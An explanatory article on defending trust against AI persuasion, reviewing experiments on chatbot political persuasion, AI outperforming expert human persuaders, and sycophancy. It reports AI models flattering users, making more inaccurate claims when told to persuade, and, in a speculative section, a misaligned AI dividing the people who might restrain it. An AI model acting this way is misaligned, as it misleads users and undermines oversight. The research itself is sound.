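# Defending trust between people against AI persuasion and manipulation

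## What information defence is and what it protects

Information defence is the collection of tools, rules and habits that help people judge what is true and whom to trust when others try to mislead them. Much of it predates computers, including handwritten signatures, newspaper corrections and laws that make political advertisers disclose who paid. AI has made it more urgent because software can now produce convincing writing, speech and video very cheaply, and can hold a separate conversation with every person its operator wants to reach.

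Most such software is built around a language model, an AI system trained to produce text, such as the one behind a chatbot. Its developers first train it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers. A program can often check answers in mathematics and reward only the correct ones, but contested political questions usually have no such check, so an answer that is fluent, agreeable and false can earn the same reward as a true one.

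Suppose a voter watches a video a few days before an election in which a candidate seems to admit to taking a bribe. She asks a chatbot whether the video is genuine, and it answers with a confident yes. Under the video she finds dozens of disgusted replies from accounts she doesn't know, some of which may be run by software.

Three things can go wrong here. The voter may come away with a false belief about the candidate. She may trust the chatbot more than its record on such questions justifies, which is harmful even if the video is real, because she will trust it just as much on the next question. Or she may decide that every stranger online is a bot and every recording is fake, and stop listening to people who are telling her the truth. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse, since a voter can avoid being fooled by fakes if she distrusts everything.

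A simpler version of the case has already occurred. In January 2024, days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, AI-generated phone calls in Joe Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 voters in the state and urged them to "save their vote" for November. The caller ID belonged to a local political official. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, working draft, March 2026) uses the episode to point out that AI has made such a deception far cheaper to carry out, while the cost of tracing and correcting it may not have fallen at the same rate.

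### Persuasion, manipulation and calibrated trust

Persuasion changes someone's beliefs or actions by giving reasons that they can inspect and reject, while manipulation does so by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement. The chatbot persuades the voter if it points her to a court record that she can open and read, but manipulates her if it invents the record or exploits a fear that she revealed in an earlier message. Elections depend on persuasion, so a defence that blocked all of it would block honest campaigning as well as fraud.

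Some cases fall in between, such as a message that contains only true, checkable statements but still misleads because the writer left out everything on the other side. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on the risks of advanced AI models, gives persuasion and manipulation a single definition and counts a significant shift of opinion as success. Such a shift is convenient to measure, but a sound argument and a forged document can produce the same one, so an experiment that records only how far opinions moved can't distinguish persuasion from manipulation.

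Calibrated trust rises and falls with the reliability of the person or source being trusted. If a chatbot correctly answers nine in ten questions of some kind, a calibrated user expects about one answer in ten to be wrong and checks accordingly. Reliability also varies by subject, so the same chatbot may be excellent on questions about how to register to vote and nearly useless on questions about a video that appeared this morning.

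Information defence should help people judge what to trust, because trusting everything and trusting nothing both lead to errors. If ten of a hundred videos are fake, a viewer who believes them all is wrong about ten, while a viewer who has learned from repeated warnings to believe none is wrong about ninety. The second viewer would still get a perfect score on a test that counted only how many fakes fooled her. A fair test of a defence therefore has to include genuine material and honest people, and count how often the defence makes its users distrust them.

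The replies under the video pose the same problem in another form. Suppose the voter assumes that each independent person who vouches for the video doubles the odds that it is genuine. Ten such people would multiply the odds by 2^10, or 1,024. But if one operator runs all ten accounts, their replies count as one opinion and should at most double the odds. The voter cannot tell from the replies whether the accounts are independent. If she trusts them all, one operator can sway her as much as a crowd could, but if she dismisses them all, she may be ignoring a real crowd.

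There is some evidence that people come to trust machines more when nothing limits that trust. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026), which reports an experiment with students on climate change, reviews earlier research in which people accepted an AI system's suggestions even when these were wrong. Deliberate friction, such as prompts that made users reflect, led them to rely on AI more critically again. Trust in verification, however, can fall, and a label that marks a video as genuine helps only viewers who trust the label. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a compounding effect in which people who lose trust in sources of information need verification more but also believe it less.

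### Where the influence comes from

The word "manipulation" usually implies a manipulator with intentions, and researchers disagree about whether a language model has any. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) sets out one solution, which is to count any output that is false or leads to a false belief as deception, whatever lies behind it. This avoids an argument about machine minds but gives up some useful analytical tools. For example, an honest error becomes hard to tell from a lie. Although the effect is what matters to the voter, the cause matters a good deal when choosing a remedy, and there are three main candidates.

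The most familiar threat is a person or state that uses AI as a tool, as whoever ordered the New Hampshire calls did. Such operations used to need many people. In *Risks from AI Persuasion* (2021), the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes cited an estimate that Chinese party workers had written about 500 million social media posts to improve attitudes towards the government, and she judged this work well suited to automation.

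A company can also mislead people without meaning to. If its product earns more when users stay longer or rate answers highly, training will favour whatever pleases them. Barnes expected systems trained on naive customer feedback to tell people what they want to hear, which would entrench their misconceptions. This tendency to agree with or flatter the user is now called sycophancy. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that methods meant to make models safe and helpful can produce it when developers optimise for user satisfaction.

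The remaining candidate is an AI system that pursues aims its developers neither intended nor noticed. The case here rests mostly on reasoning about future systems. *My techno-optimism* (2023), an essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, offers an analogy in which you are the legal slave of an eight-year-old child. Buterin asks whether, given enough time to talk, you could get the child to sign a paper that sets you free, and his instinctive answer is a strong yes.

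*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post, argues that it will generally be in people's interest to believe what such an AI tells them, and that the question is whether they notice the occasional item that is off. If that is right, calibrated trust as most people practise it has a weakness, because a user who judges a system by its track record will trust it most when it has the most to gain from a single lie. The user therefore needs some independent check on the statements that matter, even when the system's record is good.

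An AI system seeking influence could win the trust of its operators, or it could divide the people who might restrain it. Regulators, rival companies, voters and the developer's own staff would have to agree that something was wrong before they could act together. The system could prevent that agreement by setting them against one another, even if none of them believed what the system said.

### Kokotajlo and Barnes on why distrust is dangerous

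Two early essays on how this might happen focus mainly on people using AI on each other. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) begins with tools that already existed in weak form: campaigns test messages on samples of voters, recommendation systems choose what people read, and chatbots can talk to a target directly or coach a human persuader. All of these improve with more data and better language models, and none requires an AI with human-level general ability, so they could become powerful before such an AI exists. They also learn faster than past propagandists, who had to wait for slow and noisy signs of what had worked.

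Kokotajlo argues that political and religious movements would use AI persuasion tools on their own members as well as on outsiders, to make belief firmer and defection rarer. Movements with better tools would grow, and their beliefs, whether true or false, would become harder to dislodge. A society in that condition would get worse at noticing and solving problems of every kind, including controlling AI. Kokotajlo considers the decisive date to be when it becomes too late to reduce the risk from AI, which may be well before any AI takes power. Anything that damages collective judgement brings that date closer, even if no AI system has any aims.

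Kokotajlo expected persuasion tools and defences to improve gradually, with a real but not massive decline in collective judgement. He gave a 5% chance that the problem would prove more important than aligning AI systems with human intentions. One reply to the essay objected that the argument would apply to anything that changes how people deliberate, including better education, and that the important question is how persuasive ability grows relative to other abilities. Kokotajlo answered that persuasion deserves separate attention because the shift seems imminent and because it favours the ideologies of those who control the technology platforms.

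Barnes was more sceptical about the mechanism. She reasoned that evolution should have left people hard to sway on important matters in a short conversation with someone they do not trust, and the evidence that existing propaganda works was mixed. Later experiments did find measurable shifts in opinion after brief conversations with chatbots. But her main concern was influence built up over a long acquaintance. Friends and partners probably influence people far more than advertisements do, and the supply of personal attention limits this kind of persuasion. AI could make that supply almost unlimited. Her benchmark for "moderately competent persuasion" was an AI companion that, after some months, would affect the opinions of about half its users as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner does, while someone else controlled which opinions it promoted.

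She explains how distrust could sustain itself. Once people know that rival groups have highly persuasive AI, they have a sound reason to keep themselves and their children away from anything a rival group might have produced. Each group then relies only on its own sources. In the extreme case, this ends in isolated communities with little ability to cooperate, or in a stable authoritarian state. Refusing to listen is a sensible precaution for each group, but when every group does it, they can no longer settle questions with one another.

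A government cannot impose a costly safety rule if half the public thinks the evidence for it is fabricated, and two rival states cannot keep an agreement if neither believes the other's inspectors. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that if AI erodes public consensus and the enforcement of rules, society loses the means to coordinate against the larger dangers that more advanced AI may bring.

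Barnes rated the danger from persuasion on its own as perhaps ten times smaller than the danger from misaligned AI in general. She also thought that most past alarms about declining public reason had been mistaken, so she asked for a higher burden of proof. That standard is reasonable, and the proposed defences should meet it too.

### From epistemic security to defensive acceleration

The idea that a society should protect its capacity for judgement, as it protects other vital things, took shape at about the same time. In 2020 Elizabeth Seger and five colleagues wrote *Tackling Threats to Informed Decision-Making in Democratic Societies* for the defence and security programme of the Alan Turing Institute in Britain. In the subtitle they called for "epistemic security", where "epistemic" means relating to knowledge. In 2022 *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*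 cited the report in an argument about threats to humanity's survival.

Buterin made information defence part of a wider programme that he calls d/acc, for defensive (or decentralised, or differential) acceleration. Fortune (2023) described his essay as a 10,000-word response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who had called for technological progress without much restraint. Buterin shared Andreessen's enthusiasm but wanted to favour technologies that protect people over those that harm them, without handing more power to a central authority. His follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), lists the fields of the original essay as physical, biological, cyber and information defence. Information defence covers social technology that helps communities stay cohesive and keep up a good standard of discussion while others attack them.

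Information defence fits this list awkwardly. When malicious software infects a hospital, nearly everyone agrees on who the attacker is, but in a political dispute each side may sincerely see the other as the source of the lies. Many people will therefore see a defence that needs an official judge of truth as another weapon. Buterin does not want an elite to decide what is true on everyone's behalf, and he cites as a warning the World Health Organization's long delay in acknowledging that Covid spreads through the air. He prefers tools such as Community Notes, a system on the social network X that shows a correction when people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Decentralised tools can be too slow to stop a lie from spreading, however, because agreement across a divide takes time.

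The objection Buterin found most compelling is that very powerful AI may be only a few years away, in which case building better defences could take too long and governments would also have to slow the dangerous work. In response, he discussed legal liability and, if that proved too weak, a capability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Such a pause would need people across many countries to accept the same evidence of danger, so it would also depend on information defence.

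### Three mechanisms of decline

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) groups these concerns into three main mechanisms by which AI could damage people's collective ability to form accurate beliefs and reason well.

The first threat is persuasion and manipulation, in which Yang and colleagues include both deliberate misuse, such as political manipulation and incitement to crime, and unintended harms, such as those caused by sycophancy.

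Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to a tool. People have long done this with notebooks and calculators, but a chatbot can also weigh evidence for them. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes how a person may endorse a claim mainly because an AI system endorsed it, or keep a belief because the system keeps affirming it. A voter who accepts a chatbot's verdict on a video does this. If she asks for reasons and works through them, she still relies on the system but also uses her own judgement.

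There is more concern about lasting harm than evidence of it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Gerlich in which frequent users of AI tools did worse on critical thinking. Offloading, or leaving thinking to the tool, statistically linked the two. This correlation cannot show which came first, because people who dislike effortful thinking may use the tools more. The review also finds that nobody has yet established whether human-like chatbot design causes people to keep offloading, and calls for controlled experiments and long-term studies.

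People absorb and repeat what AI systems write, and later systems learn from the result. This feedback loop can shrink the range of ideas that both people and AI systems draw on. Yang and colleagues hold that it already makes expression more uniform and may eventually lead to fragmentation. Both can happen at once. Millions of people who consult similar models may come to write alike in public, while a personal assistant that tailors its answers keeps each of them from meeting unfamiliar views, a danger that *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) calls an "epistemic silo".

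Yang and colleagues expect the mechanisms to strengthen one another. A person who has stopped checking claims is easier to manipulate, and what that person then repeats becomes material for the next AI system. They also think AI could greatly improve how people reason, though not by default. All three mechanisms could lead to distrust between people, which calls for defences beyond campaigns against false claims.

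| Harm | In the voter's case | Defences that address it |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | She believes a faked confession | Provenance records (signed data on who or what made a file and how it changed); watermarks (hidden patterns that mark AI output); context notes; AI tools that check claims; warnings; limits on deception built into AI systems |
| Too much trust in an AI system | She accepts the chatbot's verdict unchecked | Warnings about persuasion; limits on flattery and manipulation built into AI systems; tools that show their evidence |
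| Too little trust in other people | She dismisses real witnesses as bots and real footage as fake | Personhood credentials (digital proof that an account holder is a real person); provenance records for genuine footage; context notes that opposing sides accept; aids to understanding between divided groups |

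## How an AI changes a person's mind in conversation

Researchers measure how persuasive a chatbot is by asking people for their opinion before and after they talk to it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used this method with adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. They then had a written conversation of two to ten exchanges with a language model instructed to persuade them of a particular position, and rated the same statements again. A control group also gave ratings but had no persuasive conversation.

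The control group matters because ratings can change for reasons other than the conversation. For example, explaining a view in writing may make someone hold it a little more or less firmly. Because people are assigned to the groups at random, these other changes should be similar in both, so the difference between the groups' final averages measures the effect of the conversation. If the people who talked to the chatbot finish at an average of 62 and the control group at 52, the effect is 10 percentage points.

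A 10-point effect is an average. Everyone might have moved by 10 points, or one person in five might have moved by 50 while the rest didn't move at all. The effect also doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides, since a participant who goes from 20 to 30 still disagrees. The ratings are self-reported a few minutes after a conversation that participants were paid to have, and they may not predict how people vote.

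### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. They randomly varied the AI persuader's features to estimate how much each one added to its persuasiveness. People who chatted with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, changed their views 41% more than people who read a 200-word message by the same model. With the larger GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%.

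The table gives the other main estimates. Persuasion is measured in points on the 0–100 scale, and accuracy is the change in the percentage of the model's claims that a fact-check rated accurate.

| Change to the persuader | Persuasion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's March 2025 version in place of its August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
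| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence, in place of a plain instruction to persuade | +2.3 | −16 for GPT-4o (March 2025), against all other instructions |
| Ten times the computing power in training | +1.6 | Better among models with identical later training, erratic among commercial ones |
| Personal information about the participant | +0.4 | No estimate |
| Training on the most persuasive earlier conversations (open models) | +0.3, indistinguishable from zero | +4.9 |

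The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size and differed in their post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. Their persuasiveness differed by more than the 3.2 points that Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. A developer could therefore make a model much more persuasive through an ordinary update, perhaps without intending to.

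The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. They trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the reader's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the trained copy chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone with modest resources could do the same and avoid whatever safeguards large companies build into their products. The method added much less to commercial models, about 0.6 points on average.

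Personalising messages added at most one point to their effect in these experiments, although much of the worry about AI persuasion concerns messages that exploit a person's profile. Some models knew the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and others also had data such as age, party and ideology. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to be persuasive. Two techniques from research on human persuasion did worse than the plain instruction: deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing, and moral reframing, which ties the argument to that person's values.

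### More claims, less accuracy

The AI models' factual claims were often wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations and had an AI system with web search rate each one, after testing its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were rated accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also identified the conversations that their statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, given the AI model, its instructions and its training. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points on average, and moved those who had disagreed at the start by 26.5 points. They contained about 22 claims each, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average conversation contained about 6 claims, 16% of them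 inaccurate.

Inaccuracy rose along with persuasive power, which could mean that false claims persuade better than true ones, or that a model under pressure to produce more claims makes more mistakes. To find out, the researchers told one large model to use fabricated information. It persuaded no better than the same model with ordinary instructions to use facts, but the test was weak because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, the number of inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. In Science Media Centre Spain's collection of expert reactions, *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* (2025), the computer scientist Daniel Gayo Avello warned against overreading the result. He noted that the researchers had found inaccuracy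 and persuasive power rising together, but had not claimed that inaccurate information is more persuasive.

### Experiments during three elections

Conversations with an AI can also shift opinions about candidates in a real election, which might be harder to move than opinions about policies. In a study published in Nature in December 2025, Lin and colleagues asked 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The participants then chatted with a model instructed to argue for one of the candidates respectfully and factually. The model shifted their opinions even though they knew it would try to persuade them, according to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

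*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published with the study, puts the average effect on American voters at 2 to 3 points after three rounds of messages. The effect was larger among people who initially opposed the candidate, and Trump supporters moved almost 4 points towards Harris. When the study's researchers repeated the experiment around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, supporters of the opposing side moved by up to 10 points. An experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also produced a double-digit shift. Voters' views on psychedelics were probably less settled than their views on Trump, which may explain much of the difference.

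David Rand, a senior author on both December papers, expressed these shifts as changes in voting intention in an AFP report that Vanguard carried. About one in 25 participants in the United States, and roughly one in ten in Canada and Poland, changed which candidate they said they would vote for. He cautioned that stated intentions are not actual votes. Vargiu and Nai compared the results with a realistic estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison is loose, because points on an attitude scale and percentage points of votes are different units, and watching an advertisement doesn't involve several rounds of replies.

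Lin and colleagues classified 27 rhetorical strategies in the conversations and found that supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of success. Bots told to avoid facts were far less persuasive. In all three countries, the models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for candidates on the right, despite instructions to stay factual. Rand thinks the models are probably reproducing patterns in their training data, because numerous studies have found that right-leaning content on the internet is less accurate. A campaign could therefore spread falsehoods through a chatbot even after telling it to be truthful.

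### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots persuade better than capable people in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three experiments, each participant rated one of ten British policy proposals, then chatted in writing with either a person or one of several leading models, without learning which. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

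The researchers recruited increasingly strong human opponents and gave most of them large incentives:

- The baseline group was 132 ordinary members of the public, with a £10 bonus for the top tenth.
- Another 87 had come through a four-round persuasion tournament that began with 1,154 entrants. They competed for prizes of up to £1,000 and earned more for each conversation the closer they came to the AI's effect.
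- The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy proposals that everyone would argue and did about eight hours of paid research.
- The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had a median of about 10,000 career conversations behind them.

| Human persuaders | Effect against the control group | AI's lead |
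|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

These figures come from a statistical model that pools the first three experiments and estimates one combined effect of about 13 points for the AI systems. The researchers also estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, and none was larger than the AI's. Of the people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

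Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them how the AI persuaded people. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the other person, and see what the AI would have written at any point in an old transcript. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which is within the range of chance. They still trailed the AI in their own experiment by 4.1 points. That figure and the 4.6 in the table come from separate calculations, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of the coaching.

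The AI's advantage in these experiments depended on being free to write far more, far faster, than a person can type. Elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' message length and made it wait about as long before sending, it tied with the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 points either way.

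The fourth experiment measured behaviour instead of opinion. Participants received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity competed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised about 7 pence more per person and the AI about 21 pence more. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is easy, so the result may not carry over to large gifts or to votes.

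### How long the effect lasts

Most of an AI's effect on people's opinions fades within months. In the 2025 British experiments, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained after the same interval. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted everyone they had tried to persuade, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their opinions again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among them the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, participants received a new pound about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the human conversations had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

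The researchers registered a plan in advance for the main experiments but not for this follow-up, and the 1.9-point estimate has a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way. Still, an effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. How much the fading matters depends on the persuader's goal. A campaign that reaches voters on the evening before an election needs its effect to last only until the polls close, but an attempt to change a country's politics over years would have to keep people talking to the AI. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or weaken.

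### Does the number of claims explain it?

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to claim density, the number of fact-checkable statements in a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation, or more than two a minute, while the slowed version made about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. The relationship was about as strong among the human groups alone and among the AI groups alone. In a model of individual conversations that included the number of claims, whether the persuader was a human or an AI made no detectable further difference.

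Participants' own ratings were consistent with this. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by roughly half as much.

A close fit across 13 averages can't establish the cause, however. Averaging over hundreds of conversations removes the differences between individuals, so almost anything that separates strong persuaders from weak ones will seem to fit well. Better-prepared people make more claims, but they also write more and probably choose better arguments. People were randomly assigned to the slowed AI, so that comparison does show that speed and length cause part of the effect. But the restriction reduced words, pace and claims together. When the researchers included both the number of claims and the number of words in their analysis, claims predicted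 persuasion better, which favours their explanation without ruling out others. For instance, a long message that arrives instantly may leave the reader less time to think of objections.

The theory has a harder time explaining the coached debaters' results. They made 54% more claims, an increase of 1.6, which implies that they made fewer than five per conversation. The slowed AI made about 12 and did no better. Yet the unrestricted AI made three times as many claims as the slowed AI and did 4.2 points better. The debaters' individual claims must have been more persuasive, or the debaters must have had some other strength that made up for the smaller number. An experiment to isolate the effect of claim density would have to vary the number of claims at random while keeping length and speed constant.

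If the number of claims does affect how persuasive an AI is, it could do so in several ways. Each claim may make the case a little more convincing, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People may also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. If they give in to claims they had no time to examine, the effect is closer to manipulation than persuasion.

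Accuracy seems to have mattered little. If people were responding to the truth of what they read, the number of accurate claims should predict persuasion at least as well as the total number of claims. But the total accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Voters in such conversations also can't rely on their own sense of whether they are being misled. Participants said whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up, and their answers had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means none and 1 a perfect match). They also felt they had learned just as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

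### Why an earlier review found a tie

Until recently the evidence suggested that AI was about as persuasive as people. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, a 2024 review, concluded that the main effect of language models would be to produce persuasive content cheaply at a roughly human level. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference between AI and humans. Its estimate favoured AI by 0.02 standard deviations, with a range from −0.05 to 0.09. This estimate is the average difference between AI and the humans in the same studies, so a value near zero doesn't mean that AI failed to persuade anyone.

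The review and the 2026 experiments mostly compared different things. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, and nine of their 12 estimates used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Seven came from single written messages, so the AI could not answer objections or keep supplying new claims. Since conversation made GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 about 50% more persuasive, a review based largely on single messages would miss much of the advantage.

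Some of the human comparisons in the review were also unusual. In one experiment, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared a chatbot running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds, and the chatbot did no better. The comparison is realistic for a political chatbot, but we learn little from it about how a person would do in the same conversation.

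The seven studies' results differed far more than chance would produce, so AI may win in some settings and lose in others even though the average is zero. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed the model, the format and the subject together, AI did much worse with single messages than in conversations, which fits this explanation. Oddly, the older GPT-3 models also did better than GPT-4. They warned against trusting the details because so many comparisons rested on only 12 estimates.

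The 2026 result is limited by its text format, which favours whoever writes fastest. The researchers had also disabled copying and pasting, so the human persuaders couldn't use prepared answers as they might elsewhere. Every conversation was between strangers, so these experiments don't show whether an AI would also out-persuade friends, doctors or colleagues, whom people already trust.

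## How AI systems win people's trust

The participants in these experiments had no history with the AI, but a voter who asks a chatbot about a candidate has probably already asked it about recipes, symptoms and work emails. Any trust she gained in it from those answers carries over to the new question. People decide whom to trust partly by cues, such as how sure a speaker sounds and whose side they take. These cues are somewhat reliable between people, because ignorance and ill will are hard to hide for long, but a chatbot can sound sure and take the user's side whether or not its answer is right.

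### Fluent and confident answers

Someone who explains the postal voting rules clearly, in detail and without hesitating has usually learned them. People who don't know the rules tend to be vague or admit they are unsure, so it is reasonable to take fluency as a sign of knowledge. But a language model has learned to write fluently about almost everything, and it writes just as fluently when its facts are wrong.

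Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, compared how well humans and an AI could defend wrong answers. Participants answered two-option questions on subjects such as physics, logic and probability, then discussed some of them with an adviser, who was either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. On the last question, human advisers persuaded participants 65% of the time when the answer was right and 33% of the time when it was wrong. For GPT-5, the figures were 78% and 63%. Human advisers did worst, at 26%, when they had to defend a wrong answer they had earlier rejected. The AI's smaller gap between right and wrong answers could be due to chance, but it fits the idea that people show their doubts when they argue and that a language model's text contains fewer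 such signs.

### Apparent neutrality

A chatbot belongs to no party and usually declines to say whom to vote for, so a user may conclude that its account of the candidates is impartial. For *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR posed as three New York voters with different politics and asked five chatbots for recommendations. All five declined at first. When the voter claimed to be in a hurry and asked for, say, the most left-leaning candidates on abortion, four of them supplied a list, and only Google's Gemini still declined. The chatbots were following preferences the voter had stated, so the lists don't show that they favour a party. But the first refusal was a poor guide to what a chatbot would do a message or two later.

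A chatbot that sounds neutral may also be repeating facts from someone with an interest in the matter, and the user may not notice. Campaigns and influence operations now write material so that chatbots will repeat it. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a nonprofit, told NPR that a chatbot's answer about a candidate may simply reflect "who worked hardest to get into it".

### Agreement with the user

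If a sensible friend hears about your quarrel and says you were right, that is evidence that you were, because the friend could have disagreed. Suppose an adviser says "you were right" to 90% of people who were right and 30% of people who were wrong. Hearing it should triple your odds of having been right (0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3). If the adviser says it to 90% of both groups, hearing it shouldn't change your odds.

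Training AI systems on user approval tends to make them flatter people. In a common method, people compare two answers and pick the one they prefer. The developer trains a scoring model to predict these choices, then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn high scores. If people picked the more flattering answer 55 times in 100, the scoring model would learn to rate flattery slightly higher. Training the language model to maximise that score could then make it flatter nearly every time, unless something else in the training counteracted this. Developers may be slow to correct the problem if flattered users come back more often.

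*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the asker's conduct 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher on average. The paper labels its chart with differences from the human rate, so the 48% is probably a gap in percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. However, the measure ignores answers that took no clear side, and the median model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 requests.

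The researchers also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were to blame. They chose posts in which the forum had found the poster at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. This selection sets the human figure at 0%, which exaggerates the gap, since a new group of readers would probably have excused some of the posters too. Cheng and colleagues report that the finding held when they used other comparisons, including the judgements of paid online raters. The third dataset contained 6,560 statements about harmful conduct, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work, and the models endorsed the conduct in 47% of their clear verdicts.

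Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States tested how such answers affect people in a conflict. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where the forum had blamed the person who posted it, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds of messages. One version of the model had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite, according to the study's 2025 preprint. Participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The table shows the difference in ratings between the sycophantic and critical versions, in points on a 1-to-7 scale.

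| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like tone (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply presented as human or AI (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own conflict (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a critical reply from the model apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. Yet participants preferred the sycophantic replies, rating the model's competence and integrity 6 to 9% higher and their likelihood of returning to it 13% higher. One conversation can therefore make someone trust a chatbot slightly more and make them less likely to apologise to a friend. A friend who gets no apology has a reason to trust that person less, although the experiments did not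 test whether this happened.

Sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may explain part of the effect. Participants also mistook flattery for impartiality. In the preprint's analysis, they described the sycophantic model in terms such as "objective" and "fair" about as often as the critical one. In the second experiment, flattery had a greater effect on participants who thought the adviser was more objective. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not detectably reduce its influence on how they saw the conflict.

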